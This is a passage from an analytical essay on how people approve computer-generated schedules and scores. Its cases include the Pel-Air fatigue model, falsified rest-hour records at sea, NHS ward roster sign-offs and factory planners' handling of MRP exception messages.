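| 23:30 to 05:30 | 79 | 4.6 hours |
| 19:30 to 03:30 | 79 | 5.6 hours |
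| 05:45 to 13:45 | 79 | 6 hours |

Starting the night shift two hours later lowers the highest score from 100 to 79, but adds only an estimated 18 minutes of sleep. A planner who needs to get a roster under 80 could do so this way while giving the drivers hardly any more rest. ITSR suggested that companies using only the score consider using the sleep estimate as well. It also advised them to look at scores in narrow bands, because a broad band such as 40 to 80 can hide a cluster just under the limit.

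If a company approves every roster with a fatigue score below 80, its approver only makes a comparison that the program could make alone. The limit also misses the same kind of bad roster every time. It will never stop an endless run of shifts that start at 23:30, because that roster scores below 80, whereas a planner who overlooks one bad roster may notice the next one like it.

### Pel-Air: pilots with no duty on record

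On 18 November 2009 an air ambulance jet operated by the Australian company Pel-Air was flying a patient from Samoa to Norfolk Island. It arrived at night under low cloud, without enough fuel to reach another airport. After four unsuccessful approaches the pilots ditched in the sea. All six people on board survived, two with serious injuries. A Senate inquiry criticised the first investigation and recommended reopening it. The ATSB's report on the second investigation, *Fuel planning event, weather-related event and ditching involving Israel Aircraft Industries Westwind* (2017), lists 36 safety factors.

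Fatigue management was one of many safety issues, and the ATSB found it difficult to conclude that fatigue had contributed to the ditching. The aircraft had left Samoa without full tanks after inadequate fuel planning, and the crew did not ask for enough weather information before they passed the last point where they could turn back. The captain had slept about four hours at most during the day before the flight, and was probably tired enough for it to affect his performance, but the ATSB could not easily attribute his errors to fatigue because he could have made them without being tired. The case is more informative about how Pel-Air approved duties, because the investigators also examined several months of ordinary rosters.

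Pel-Air's limit for pilots' fatigue scores was 75, which CASA, Australia's aviation regulator, had proposed in 2002. Before assigning a flight, the operations manager entered the expected duty times into the FAID software. If a pilot scored above 75, the company chose another pilot, delayed the flight, added time off or declined the job. If the score was lower, it assumed the pilot could do the work. The manual did not require anyone to ask how the pilot had slept, and pilots said nobody ever did. They could volunteer that they were tired, and many said they had suggested changes such as a later start, which the company could usually accommodate.

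FAID was a poor fit for this kind of flying. The pilots flew little and spent much of their time on standby, ready to depart within two hours, sometimes for weeks at a stretch. The company did not count standby as work or enter it into FAID, so a pilot called out after a week of standby had no duty on record. According to the ATSB, such a pilot starting work at 8 a.m. would have to continue for about 42 hours before the score reached the limit of 75.

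The 42 hours are hard to reconcile with the 21 to 22 hours awake that supposedly matched a score of 80. Different assumptions about the week before may explain the discrepancy. According to the ATSB, when researchers used FAID on rosters without information about that week, they assumed an ordinary working week followed by a free weekend. Pel-Air's pilots had a blank week instead.

The crew that ditched had such a week. They flew out overnight, on duty from 22:00 to 06:30 Sydney time, and then had about eight hours off during the day. The roster showed their second duty from 14:00 to 03:30. Their highest scores were 28 for the first duty and 51 for the second. The manual normally required a 10-hour break, but when the ATSB entered one into FAID, the scores hardly changed.

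The ATSB also tried two other models, SAFE and FAST, which take more factors into account. Under both, the crew was comfortably within the limits during the accident flight, but beyond them by the last leg of the planned trip, from Melbourne to Sydney. Lengthening the break to 10 hours worsened these results because it pushed the end of the second duty into the early morning. A rule that seems safer can therefore produce a more tiring roster, and a good model can reveal this.

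The investigators also tested several rosters from the previous six months on which a Westwind pilot had scored more than 50. In most of them the FAID score stayed well below 75, while SAFE, FAST or both exceeded their own limits. Typically the pilot had worked little in the past week and then did one or two long duties, much of them at night. The comparison shows that these rosters passed partly because of the model Pel-Air had chosen. It does not prove that they were unsafe, because nobody had measured how tired the pilots were. The US rail regulator compared FAID with FAST in 2010 and concluded that someone with a FAID score between 70 and 80 could be extremely fatigued.

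Pel-Air's manual contained a better check. If a duty was going to exceed 15 hours, or a pilot already at work received an extra duty, a manager had to ask both pilots about their recent sleep and about their own and each other's alertness. The check did not apply to pilots called out from standby, and the Westwind operations manager had never used it when assigning duties.

The score also affected what the company learned afterwards. Pilots generally reported on fatigue only when the company asked them to, after a score above 75, so a tired crew with a low score was unlikely to be noticed before or after the flight. Managers said they had sometimes delayed or declined flights because of a high score or a tired pilot, but the company never formally recorded this, so the detection rate can't be estimated.

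CASA had encouraged operators to use FAID in the early 2000s, but by 2004 it was telling Pel-Air not to rely on it alone. The company rewrote its manual, and its compliance manager learned how the model worked. That manager left in August 2008, and nobody else at the company seems to have known FAID in detail. Some pilots told investigators that the scores did not match how tired they felt. The ATSB (2017) found that Pel-Air had overemphasised the scores and lacked the expertise to understand the model's limitations and assumptions.

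After the accident, Pel-Air introduced a form with a few questions about recent sleep and rest, to be completed before standby pilots were assigned a charter flight. The company gave air ambulance crews three hours instead of two to respond to a call, and limited continuous standby to 28 days, followed by at least eight days off. It also added face-to-face fatigue training and longer rest after duties that crossed more than three time zones. The ATSB accepted that these steps had reduced the risk, although they did not address every part of the problem.

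The form brings back the question that the score had replaced, but the answers are not fully reliable either. Most people underestimate their own fatigue, and the captain of the ditched aircraft reported that he had not felt tired. ITSR had also warned rail companies that requiring workers to declare how much they had slept could not make up for a badly designed roster.

FAID's published guidance had not explained what happens after a week without work. In October 2017 its supplier, InterDynamics, put a warning on its website that the first night shift after several days off gets a low score, according to the ATSB (2017). ITSR had told rail companies the same thing seven years earlier. On 1 December 2017 Australia's national rail safety regulator, ONRSR, passed on the Pel-Air findings in *ATSB investigation report findings on use of bio-mathematical models of human fatigue* (2017) and repeated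 that companies could not rely solely on a model. By then regulators had been giving much the same advice for 13 years. Explaining the limits of a score may achieve little while comparing it with a threshold is still the quickest way to approve a roster.

### Britain withdraws its fatigue index

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), used to offer a free spreadsheet called the Fatigue and Risk Index. Its fatigue score has a more concrete meaning than FAID's. According to HSE's *The development of a fatigue / risk index for shiftworkers*, the score is the average probability, in per cent, that a worker will be extremely sleepy, defined as 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale where 9 means fighting sleep. A worker on a night shift that scores 45 therefore has a 45% chance of struggling to stay awake.

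HSE did not specify a limit for the fatigue score. But a 2008 survey of British railway companies found that the great majority of their working patterns scored below 30 to 35 for day shifts and 40 to 45 for night shifts, and these figures came to serve as "indicative thresholds". HSE pointed out that typical practice was not the same as good practice, and that a company below the figures could often reasonably do more. A description of current practice can become a pass mark in this way even when the regulator declines to set one.

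HSE removed the index from its website in June 2021 for three reasons. The spreadsheet ran on an old version of Excel. HSE also thought the design needed to make the tool's outputs, limitations and proper role easier to understand. Finally, people had misused the index to justify work patterns that clearly needed further action against fatigue. HSE gave no number of cases, so it is unclear how common such misuse was.

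HSE wanted planners to begin with its guidance on shift work, use the index to compare possible schedules, and then ask staff how tiring they found the result. A manager misuses the index by choosing a roster first, calculating a score to defend it, and stopping there if the score is below 45.

After withdrawing the index, HSE allowed people who had a copy to keep using it if they had the necessary expertise. Network Rail, which owns and runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, offered the index with instructions "following feedback". Its *Fatigue Reduction* page lists HSE's reasons for the withdrawal just above the offer.

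### The case for keeping the score

Planners have good reason to want a fatigue score, because the same hours always produce the same score, regardless of staff shortages or complaints. A person who approves rosters by judgement alone may be stricter on Monday than on Friday, and can't easily compare hundreds of them.

Scores can also reveal bad patterns that people and simpler rules miss. In New South Wales, the legal limits on train drivers' hours took no account of the time of day and did not restrict night work, so a long run of night shifts could be legal and still receive a high fatigue score. ITSR said models, used within their limits, could help identify fatigue problems that other quantitative measures did not show. HSE still considered its index useful for comparing schedules and finding the worst shift within a schedule.

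The Pel-Air investigation also supports this defence. The operator turned down or delayed some flights because of a score, and a manager can probably justify that to a client more easily with a number above a fixed limit than with an impression that the pilot sounded tired. The ATSB itself used models to find the questionable rosters. Nobody measured how many bad rosters Pel-Air's manager would have stopped without FAID, so there is no evidence that unaided judgement would have done better.

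A high score is a good reason to change a roster, because the hours alone are likely to make most people tired. But a low score means only that the hours show none of the problems the model covers, so the approver still has to find out how long people will have been awake, what sleep they have had and how demanding the work is. ITSR likewise told companies not to rely on the score alone to decide whether a roster needed a risk assessment.

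### Rest-hour records at sea

Pel-Air entered its real duty times, but the hours recorded on ships are often false. International rules require at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 and 77 in any seven days, which still allows a 91-hour working week. The seafarer and either the master or another authorized person must sign the record, according to DatamarNews' *Three-Year Study Exposes Gaps in Work/Rest Compliance at Sea*. The program in DNV's *Work and rest hours software*, which is typical of what crews use, checks the hours against the rules, reports violations to the ship and the company, and prints the official form for the master to sign.

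Suppose an officer works 15 hours on a busy day in port. That leaves nine hours of rest, and the program marks the entry in red. If the officer deletes one hour of work, the program calculates 10 hours of rest and the entry turns green. Both calculations are correct, but the officer still had nine hours of rest.

Unlike the approval of a roster, the signature on a rest-hour record comes after the work is done and cannot prevent it. But a false record removes a reason the company would otherwise have to send more crew or let the ship wait next time.

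*A culture of adjustment* (Baumler, De Klerk and colleagues, 2020), a World Maritime University study, is based on interviews with 81 people, including seafarers, port inspectors, company representatives and accident investigators. A serving shipmaster interviewed the seafarers, and the researchers avoided words such as "forging", which might have put people off in earlier surveys. All 20 seafarers had either adjusted rest-hour records or seen others do so. That sample is too small to tell how common the practice is across the industry, but their accounts show how it works.

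Some seafarers described changing entries just to clear the red that marked violations. One officer's company received the records every week and asked the crew to explain each violation, so they adjusted the records to avoid the questions. Senior officers and office staff could change other people's entries. An accident investigator said that some programs would not let the user save and close the record unless it complied. At least one program marked altered entries in blue, but the colour did not show whether the user had corrected a typing mistake or hidden a violation.

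The university followed this with an online survey in the second half of 2022. *Quantifying an inconvenient truth* (Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 6,304 valid responses.

| Answer | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Exceed the work or rest limits at least once a month | 88.3% |
| Record their hours in dedicated software | 75.8% |
| The software indicates when they exceed a limit (software users only) | 93.6% |
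| Sometimes adjust the record when they exceed a limit | 64.3% |
| Do not adjust the record | 31.6% |
| Crews usually adjust records to avoid findings at inspections | 80.2% |
| Crews usually adjust records to avoid problems with the company | 75.0% |
| Crews usually adjust records for financial benefit | 31.1% |

These percentages are less precise than they look. The respondents were volunteers reached by 51 organizations through websites, social media and their own members. Officers made up 76% of respondents, although about 55% of all seafarers are in the lower ranks. The researchers point out that they had over 16 times as many responses as they needed, but a large sample does not help if people with a grievance were more likely to take part. The share who said they never adjusted records ranged from 14.7% to 58.8% depending on where the ship was registered. Even at the top of that range,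 about four in ten did not say this. Deck officers, who also check stowage plans, reported the most adjustment.

The software did not start the practice. Bhatia and colleagues cite surveys of British seafarers from 2005 and 2006 in which only 37.3% said they never under-recorded their hours. They also cite a 2004 finding by MAIB that rest records on many ships were inaccurate and almost always showed compliance. But they conclude that today's programs help people tamper with records by pointing out a violation and then allowing the record to be changed. A warning before the shift could lead the master to find a replacement or postpone a job, but after the shift only the record can be changed.

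The countersignature then adds very little. The master works for the same company as the rest of the crew, faces the same inspectors and may have the right to edit the entries. On the Annabella, the chief officer approved a bad plan because two computer programs had hidden the error from him, but a master who signs a record marked green may know that the crew worked through the night. In that case, more training or a clearer screen would not help, because the people involved already know about the problem.

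Crews also gain little from recording their hours honestly. Only half of the respondents in the 2022 survey said they reported violations to their company. About two-thirds said the company responded to such reports by questioning how the ship was managed, and 49.1% said it instructed the ship to adjust the record. Only 22.4% said it sent additional crew. Baumler and colleagues consider undersized crews the root cause of both the violations and the false records. A company representative told them that crews would get more colleagues only if they filled in their hours correctly, since otherwise there was no proof of a shortage. But an officer on a temporary contract who does so risks immediate trouble with the company, and the extra crew may never come.

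Outside inspections do not reliably catch false rest-hour records. Port inspectors told Baumler and colleagues that they rarely checked whether the records were accurate because they lacked time and clear grounds for a closer look. Bhatia's doctoral research, which included interviews with 55 port inspectors and data from 16,551 inspections, found that inspectors needed help to detect violations, DatamarNews reported. False records can also mislead accident investigators. After an accident involving the ship Mika, Italian investigators could not assess the crew's fatigue because they had no reliable record of its hours.

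Some seafarers interviewed in 2020 insisted that they would never falsify the ship's official logbook, which they saw as part of their profession, but regarded the rest-hour form as paperwork for auditors. Accident investigators were less sure about the logbook, and some had found false entries there too. Still, the contrast suggests that people take more care over a record if they can see a use for it themselves.

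One officer proposed that the software limit who can change another person's entries and record who made each change, when and why. Some ships use cards to record when crew start and stop work, but a manager can still edit the data. Baumler and colleagues doubted that technology could solve what they considered a social problem. Respondents to the later survey also ranked realistic crew numbers and revised rules on working hours above tamper-proof monitoring. A few companies had already acted on the workload. One added an extra seafarer for passages through the Panama Canal, and another told a ship to anchor after leaving port until its crew had rested.

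## Hospital ward rosters with two levels of approval

Pel-Air's operations manager approved duties alone, by comparing a fatigue score with a limit. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), a ward roster normally needs two approvals, one from the ward manager and one from a matron, a senior nurse who oversees several wards. Internal auditors have examined these approvals on ordinary wards, which partly offsets the bias of accident investigations towards failure. But the auditors mostly checked who approved each roster and when, and only occasionally whether the roster was good.

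### What the software fills in and what people check

A ward roster usually covers four weeks. It starts from a template of the shifts the ward has to fill, based on its funded staffing. An "auto-roster" function can then assign shifts to individual staff according to rules about rest, skills and agreed working patterns. Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust's *Electronic Rostering Policy* (2024) tells wards to run this function first for staff with fixed or flexible arrangements, then for nights, then for days, and to assign the remaining shifts by hand.

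The software also scores the finished roster on a screen called the Roster Analyser. *Roster Analyser SOP* (Miah, 2026), a procedure for hospital staff in East London, describes a safety score that covers unfilled shifts, missing skills and shifts without a nurse in charge. Other scores cover the budget, fairness, annual leave and how well the roster uses people's contracted hours. The screen's background shows blue sky for a good roster and a thunderstorm for a very poor one.

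People still do much of the rostering themselves. Cardiff and Vale University Health Board, the public body that runs NHS services in a part of Wales, used auto-rostering on 15% of rosters at the first audit, 38% at the second and 49% at the third, according to its *Follow-Up* (2026). The software's share of the shifts may be lower, because a roster counts as auto-rostered even if the manager then assigned most of it by hand. The first audit, printed in the board's *Audit & Assurance Committee Meeting* (2024), found that auto-rostering didn't work as intended because the rules in the system were out of date.

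A matron therefore usually reviews a roster that combines the computer's assignments, the ward manager's choices and staff requests. A matron who approves it without reading it may be relying more on a colleague than on the computer, so these audits are better evidence about sign-off in general than about automation bias.

In Wolverhampton the ward manager must approve the roster seven weeks before it starts. The manager should first make sure that each shift has enough people with the right skills, that the hours are legal, that the ward stays within budget and that staff requests have been treated fairly. The matron has until six weeks before the start to approve or reject the roster, and is supposed to check it against the trust's performance measures and challenge bad practice. If the matron rejects it, the two revise it together until they agree. The policy tells both of them to use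 the Roster Analyser, under the same six headings, so both can easily miss a fault that the Analyser misses.

### Swansea Bay: twelve rosters and three rejections

The most detailed record of the two approvals is *Nurse Rostering* (2023), NHS Wales Audit and Assurance Services' report on Swansea Bay University Health Board. Auditors sampled two rosters from each of six wards, one starting on 5 June 2022 and the other on 28 August. Ward managers had to approve the June roster by 17 April and matrons by 24 April. For the August roster, which the health board counted as September's, the deadlines were 10 and 17 July.

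| Ward and roster | Ward-level approval | Final approval | Working days late (final) | Earlier rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, June | 13 April | 22 April | On time | |
| 1, September | 10 July | 18 July | 1 | |
| 2, June | 26 April | 26 April | 2 | Yes |
| 2, September | 12 August | 12 August | 20 | Yes |
| 3, June | 15 April | 22 April | On time | |
| 3, September | 10 July | 29 July | 10 | |
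| 4, June | 14 April | 22 April | On time | |
| 4, September | 11 July | 29 July | 10 | |
| 5, June | 18 May | 18 May | 18 | Yes |
| 5, September | 2 July | 29 July | 10 | |
| 6, June | 15 April | 10 May | 12 | |
| 6, September | 4 July | 27 July | 8 | |

Nine of the twelve final approvals missed the deadline, by an average of ten working days, but all twelve came at least 16 days before the roster began. The health board approved rosters an average of 5.3 weeks ahead in June and 5.5 in September, compared with 3.45 and 3.94 weeks for health bodies of similar size. The auditors gave it "reasonable assurance", the second-best of their four main ratings.

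The three rejections are evidence that approval was not purely a ritual. The audit does not record the reasons for them, so we can't tell how good the checking was. A matron may have found an unsafe night shift or merely a wrongly entered holiday. Even if the twelve rosters were a random sample, three rejections would be compatible with a true rejection rate anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

After each rejection, both levels approved the new version on the same day. The ward manager and the matron may have fixed the roster together, as set out in Wolverhampton's policy, or the matron may have approved the new version without looking at it again. The dates fit both explanations. On ward 2, the matron gave both approvals to the September roster. The auditors accepted this because the earlier rejection showed scrutiny, but that scrutiny applied to the rejected version. The log shows no check by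 a second person of the version that staff worked.

The longer gaps are also hard to interpret. Ward 5's September roster waited 27 days for its final approval, but it may have been unopened for 26 of them. Three of the final approvals fell on Friday 22 April, the last working day before the deadline, and three more on Friday 29 July. It looks as if people were clearing a backlog, though they may still have checked each roster carefully. The auditors could not ask the ward managers because the health board, which was dealing with strikes and heavy workloads, advised against contacting them.

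The Roster Analyser is supposed to compare the cost of a roster with the ward's budget, but nobody had entered the budgets, so its budget indicator was always green. The health board said it did not have the staff to enter them, given the many pay grades involved. A matron who relied on the green light would have approved any overspend, much as Annabella's chief officer relied on an alarm that could not go off. Unlike the ship, the hospital had another chance to catch the error, because finance staff attended separate meetings where rosters were scrutinized.

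The approved roster is also not necessarily the one that people work. The auditors noted that wards commonly change a roster several times after approval, to cover sickness or because patients need more care.

### What auditors found at other hospitals

At Cardiff and Vale, the first audit covered six wards over six months in 2023. Most rosters were late. Several managers had also created, approved and published their own rosters, although the procedure allowed only senior nurses to give final approval. Swansea used the same software, HealthRoster, but its auditors were told that ward managers there could not give both approvals. This may be because the two health boards set up users' access differently, but the Swansea auditors did not test the access settings.

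Self-approval did not lead to obvious breaches of working-time law in Cardiff. The auditors gave the six wards their best rating, "substantial assurance", for complying with it. A missing second check is still a weakness, but it does not prove that the rosters were bad.

Cardiff and Vale then tried to get more rosters approved on time by sending out weekly and monthly reports, showing the figures on a live dashboard and having its directors of nursing review them. Of 3,146 rosters from the end of March 2025 to early January 2026, 53% were late and 3% had no final approval. In the previous audit, 49% of 2,780 were late and 6% had no final approval. The 53% includes one four-week period in which 278 of 284 rosters were late. Without that period, 49% were late, the same as in the previous audit. The six wards from the first audit had not improved either.

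At least 57 of the 99 unapproved rosters were for periods that had begun by 9 November 2025, so the wards had apparently worked them without final approval. A ward has to stay open even if a matron has not approved its roster, so the deadline for approval is not an approval gate in the strict sense.

The same is true of many temporary shifts. *Temporary Staffing Costs* (2024), by NHS Wales Audit and Assurance Services, examined how Cardiff and Vale used agency staff and its "bank", its own pool of temporary workers. In housekeeping, staff had entered 167 of 201 bank shifts into the system only after the shift had started. Managers had apparently agreed to these shifts verbally and may have made a real decision then, but refusing the electronic request could no longer prevent the shift.

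Nurses' agency shifts needed a written justification and a senior signature. In a sample of 40 shifts, the auditors found both for 20, a justification without approval for four, and no request on file for 16. One employee had been booking bank shifts for themselves since January 2023, some of them 130 days ahead. The employee claimed a higher pay grade than the one advertised for these shifts, which cost about £36,000. HealthRoster prevented people from giving themselves overtime, but the health board said the software could not do the same for bank shifts. The board promised a new approval process and weekly monitoring instead.

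At Cardiff and Vale, managers are supposed to confirm after each shift that somebody worked it, but from April to December 2025 they left 10,317 shifts unconfirmed. The e-rostering team, which runs the software, now cancels such shifts before the data go to payroll. That prevents wrong payments, but a nurse who did work the shift may go unpaid because a manager forgot to confirm it.

An earlier audit at another Welsh health board, Hywel Dda, was largely favourable. NHS Wales Audit and Assurance Services' *Rostering* (2020) covered seven wards and departments. Six produced their rosters at least four weeks ahead, as the policy then required. The software did not let the people who made the rosters verify their own shifts, and the auditors confirmed that senior managers verified those shifts instead.

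But the shifts actually worked often lacked the required mix of staff. One ward had 81 such shifts in four weeks, while two others had three each. Managers on the worst wards pointed to sickness and unfilled posts. An approver could not have foreseen all the sickness, and rejecting a roster would not have filled the posts. The auditors also checked five people's shifts in each place and found one person who had repeatedly broken the rest rules, partly through overtime, and who worked five nights in a row in one week. Some of that overtime may have been added after approval, so neither finding shows that the approvers missed anything.

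### Hywel Dda: leave outside the limits

The best evidence on how well managers check rosters comes from a later audit at Hywel Dda, because it compared approved rosters with a rule. Annual leave was supposed to take up between 11% and 18% of nursing time. If too many people are away at once, the ward has to hire temporary staff, and if too few are, the leave piles up for later. The audit, NHS Wales Audit and Assurance Services' *Nursing Management* (2024), covered five wards over six weeks of the summer holidays and found that managers had approved rosters that broke the rule for four of them.

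The audit gives 48 weekly leave figures for those four wards, with registered nurses and healthcare support workers counted separately. Twenty are outside the range. Six of these miss it by less than one percentage point, which an approver might reasonably let pass, but others are much further out. Registered nurses in one team spent 24.1% of their time on leave in the week of 5 August, and support workers on one ward spent only 4.5% in the week of 29 July.

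Both approvers could have caught this by comparing a percentage with a limit. They may have noticed it and approved the roster anyway. Staff at Hywel Dda request leave for the whole year in advance, so a matron who finds too many people away in August would have to cancel holidays or leave the roster as it is. The ship's officers had a similar problem when they received a plan after five layers of containers were already on board. A limit on leave works better if it is applied when the manager grants the leave than when the matron approves the roster. The sample probably looks worse than the average ward, because the auditors chose it after studying figures on leave, sickness and temporary staff.

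Hywel Dda was already changing who gives the final approval. In September 2024 it began a trial on 25 wards in which the ward manager and the senior nurse together give the first approval and the e-rostering team gives the final one. That team had previously audited rosters after the event, and wards had not always acted on its findings. Now it can withhold approval until they do. The team should be good at catching excess leave or unused hours, and it has no ward of its own to protect. It is less likely to know that two particular nurses are too inexperienced to run a night shift together, so the senior nurse still has to check for that. The audit took place too early to show whether the trial reduced the number of bad rosters.

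### Why hospitals measure the date and not the check

NHS England and NHS Improvement's *E-rostering the clinical workforce* (2020), the national guidance, recommends that hospital boards be told at least monthly what percentage of rosters were approved six weeks ahead. It also recommends reporting the share of shifts that the software fills and how far staff's hours differ from their contracted hours. None of its board-level measures counts rejected rosters or the errors that approvers found.

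The six-week target lets staff plan their lives and gives managers time to fill gaps from the bank instead of paying an agency. Early approval also leaves time to correct a bad roster, whereas the officers on the YM Efficiency had no time to make corrections.

Judged by approval deadlines, a matron who catches an error looks worse than one who misses it. Ward 2's manager in Swansea first approved the June roster on 10 April, a week early. If the matron had accepted that version by 24 April, the roster would have met both deadlines. The matron rejected it, so the roster missed both, and the table of dates lists the ward manager's approval as seven working days late. On ward 5, the first version was three days early and the final one 23 working days late. The three rejected rosters account for three of the four missed ward-level deadlines in the sample.

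A matron can avoid rejecting a roster by calling the ward manager before it is submitted, or by approving it on time and asking for changes afterwards. Both could be good checks, but the log would not record them as rejections. A hospital with few rejections may therefore check its rosters more closely than its log shows.

It is unclear whether the target makes people approve carelessly. About half of Cardiff and Vale's rosters are late despite reminders, so many managers evidently do not feel forced to approve on time. But the target does affect what gets attention. Cardiff's auditors rated late rosters a high-priority problem and managers approving their own rosters a medium-priority one. Wolverhampton aims to have 80% of rosters approved six weeks ahead and refers late approvals to a more senior manager. Its policy has no similar step for a roster that a matron approved without checking.

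The checklists vary in how much they cover patient safety. The table compares the national checklist for use before final approval, the form that matrons in Wolverhampton fill in, and the Roster Analyser as Miah describes it.

| Item | National checklist | Wolverhampton matron's form | Roster Analyser |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts filled | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual leave | Are the hours accurate? | Is it 11–17%? | Yes |
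| New staff added, leavers removed | Yes | No | No |
| Mix of skills | No | Yes | Yes |
| A nurse in charge of each shift | No | No | Yes |
| Shifts that break the rules | No | No | Yes |
| Cost against budget | No | No | Yes |

The national checklist mostly covers whether the data are correct. This matters because a roster could otherwise assign shifts to nurses who have left the hospital. But an approver could tick all five boxes for a roster with no experienced nurse on Sunday. Elsewhere, the guidance says approval should follow an analysis of whether the roster is safe, fair and within budget. Its audit tool covers the mix of skills, but the only question about final approval is whether a process for it exists.

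The East London procedure begins with timeliness too, and the system sends reminders to both approvers. The system will not accept an approval while a leave request is undecided. A shift without a nurse in charge lowers the score, but Miah does not mention it blocking approval. The procedure does tell staff to check the number of people assigned to each shift rather than rely on how the roster looks. Under the trust's policy, ELFT (2025), senior managers are expected to produce analysis reports as well as approve rosters to the agreed timetable.

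In March 2026, Wales approved a common framework for building, governing and evaluating rosters, *Rostering Principles* (NHS Wales Performance and Improvement, 2026). Hospitals that also want to evaluate the approvals already have some of the data. For each roster, East London's statistics page lists both approvers and their approval dates, the date of any rejection, the percentage of shifts with warnings and the percentage changed since approval. A hospital could use these to find out how often its matrons reject rosters or approve them with warnings still showing. To estimate a detection rate, somebody would also have to judge a sample of rosters independently, including the first versions that matrons sent back. Auditors at Hywel Dda did part of this for one rule by recalculating the leave on rosters that had already passed.

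## Factory planners: ignoring some computer proposals and accepting others unexamined

A matron has about four weeks between ward rosters, while a factory planner gets a new list of proposals after every planning run, often nightly or weekly, and may be responsible for thousands of parts. Field studies mostly find that planners change or ignore a large share of what the software proposes. But the same planner can also release hundreds of other orders without opening them.

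### A new list after every planning run

Some items on the list are new orders, which the planner can firm one at a time, release in bulk or leave to an automatic rule. The rest are exception messages about existing orders. According to Oracle's *How Plan Recommendations Are Released*, a planner can reschedule or cancel purchase orders, factory work orders and transfers between sites. For purchases and transfers, the planner can also change the software's suggested values before releasing them.

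The messages vary widely in importance. Wilhelmsen, a maritime company, lists several kinds in the help pages for its planning software. One means that demand for a part exceeds available stock, another that orders are still open although stock already covers demand, and a third that cost information is missing. A shortage can stop production, while a surplus order ties up money and missing cost data may not affect the plan. A planner who gives every message equal attention will have too little left for the shortages.

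Some messages need no response, because MRP plans are "nervous", meaning that a small change in demand can alter many orders. The consultancy Factory Physics points out that a feasible plan can become infeasible even when demand falls. For example, the garden pump factory has 30 finished pumps and 30 motors in stock, and 120 more motors will arrive at the start of week 4. It builds pumps in batches that each cover two weeks of sales, and schedules a batch for the week when finished pumps would otherwise run out. It expects to sell 20 pumps in week 5. Then a customer cancels 10 pumps due in week 2.

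| Week | Sales before | Batch before | Sales after | Batch after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | – | 20 | – |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 10 | – |
| 3 | 20 | – | 20 | 120 |
| 4 | 100 | 120 | 100 | – |

The finished pumps now last until the end of week 2, so the software moves the first batch to week 3. That batch must also cover the large sales of week 4, so it grows from 30 pumps to 120. This leaves the factory 90 motors short, and the software sends the planner a message to bring the motor order forward by a week. A planner who sees what caused the shortage can ignore the message, build 20 pumps in week 3 from the motors in stock, and build the other 100 when the new motors arrive.

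Ignoring the message is good planning here. But the message would have looked the same if sales had really gone up, and a planner who has ignored 50 harmless messages may not investigate the next one.

### Clearing 25,000 messages a week

Factory Physics describes a talk at an SAP user conference by someone from one of the 50 largest US companies by revenue. SAP and the company's management had urged planners to respond to every exception message, and the company hired the consulting firm Accenture to handle about 25,000 a week. Accenture's staff in India processed the messages at the end of each week, and on Monday the planners returned to a new planning run and new messages.

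Handling 25,000 messages at one minute each takes about 417 hours, which is more than ten people can do in a 40-hour week. A minute is enough to change a date on a screen but not to ask a supplier whether the new date is possible. The people handling the messages were not the planners, who were more likely to know which suppliers were in trouble. The company could have reported that it answered every message even if nobody had judged whether the changes made sense.

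The story is second-hand, and Factory Physics had a reason to pick a striking example because it sells a planning method that it says reduces the number of messages. It does not say how many of the changes were mistakes.

Responding to everything may not improve deliveries either. IESE Insight's *Don't let "planning bullwhip" sting your performance* describes Oerlikon Contraves, a Swiss defence supplier whose on-time delivery remained low although planners worked hard rescheduling open orders and updating lead times. Such corrections can add to the delays. If planners respond to late parts by entering longer lead times, the software proposes the next orders earlier, so more orders wait in the same workshop and each takes longer.

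There is little direct evidence that factory planners check less carefully over the years. The Accenture story is about a company that handed the messages to outsiders, not about planners who gradually stopped checking. To show a decline, researchers would have to measure what the same planners catch when the software is new and again a year or two later. Field studies have mostly compared planners' decisions with the software's proposals, which measures how often planners depart from a proposal but not how closely they looked at it.

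### Planners who set aside a sound plan

Fransoo and Wiers compared planners' actual decisions with a computer system's proposals and found that the planners largely disregarded the system. The planners departed from its proposals more when the planning problem was more complex. A common explanation for overrides is that the software's model of the factory is wrong. It may leave out, for instance, that workers have to clean a machine between two products. That can hardly explain these overrides, because the system's model was adequate.

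Frequent overriding is the opposite of rubber-stamping, but it may stop bad orders only by chance. Suppose a planner replaces 35% of 1,000 proposals out of habit, and 20 of the 1,000 are bad. On average, the planner replaces 7 bad proposals and 343 good ones.

An override rate of 35% would not be unusual. *Human Aspects of Scheduling* (Boasson, 2007) cites studies in which users departed from scheduling systems' recommendations 30% to 40% of the time on average. A senior analyst at one large company told Boasson that the figure was around 10%. Companies may differ that much, or the analyst may have underestimated the rate.

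Overriding some proposals can also spoil the ones a planner accepts, because the software works out orders together and assumes that the factory will carry out all of them. If a planner halves the order for motors but releases the order for pump housings in full, half the housings will sit in the warehouse. Boasson describes a simulation in which users' changes spoiled an optimized schedule so badly that a simple short-term plan did nearly as well, and sometimes better. A planner who expects colleagues to ignore the schedule therefore has a good reason to ignore it too.

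Companies that own such systems tend to assume that overrides lose them money, but Boasson thinks some overrides may save them from larger losses.

### How one planner can do both

Planning some jobs by hand leaves less time to check the others. For example, a planner might get 400 proposals one morning, 60 of them for the factory's busiest machine. The planner knows those customers well, works out the 60 jobs by hand and changes 40 of them. The planner then has half an hour for the other 340 proposals, and so releases them all with one click.

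Planners had no chance of catching bad proposals among the 340 orders they released in bulk, but the log records 40 overrides out of 400, a 10% rate that looks like attentive review. A manager would notice the problem only by calculating the override rate separately for orders that planners opened and orders they released in bulk. Fransoo and Wiers found that planners departed more from the software on complex problems, which fits this pattern because a planner's own knowledge seems most useful there. But their finding is not evidence that planners approved the simple orders without examining them.

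Ignoring a message can also amount to approval. If the software recommends cancelling an order and the planner does nothing, the supplier still delivers. Where orders are firmed automatically, new ones are also released if the planner does nothing.

Anaplan's order automation lets a company set formal rules for which recommended orders go out automatically and which need a planner's review. *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning* (Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg, 2025) proposes predicting whether a planner will adjust a recommendation. The paper notes that when the software is well tuned, adjustments can be rare and may even make the results worse.

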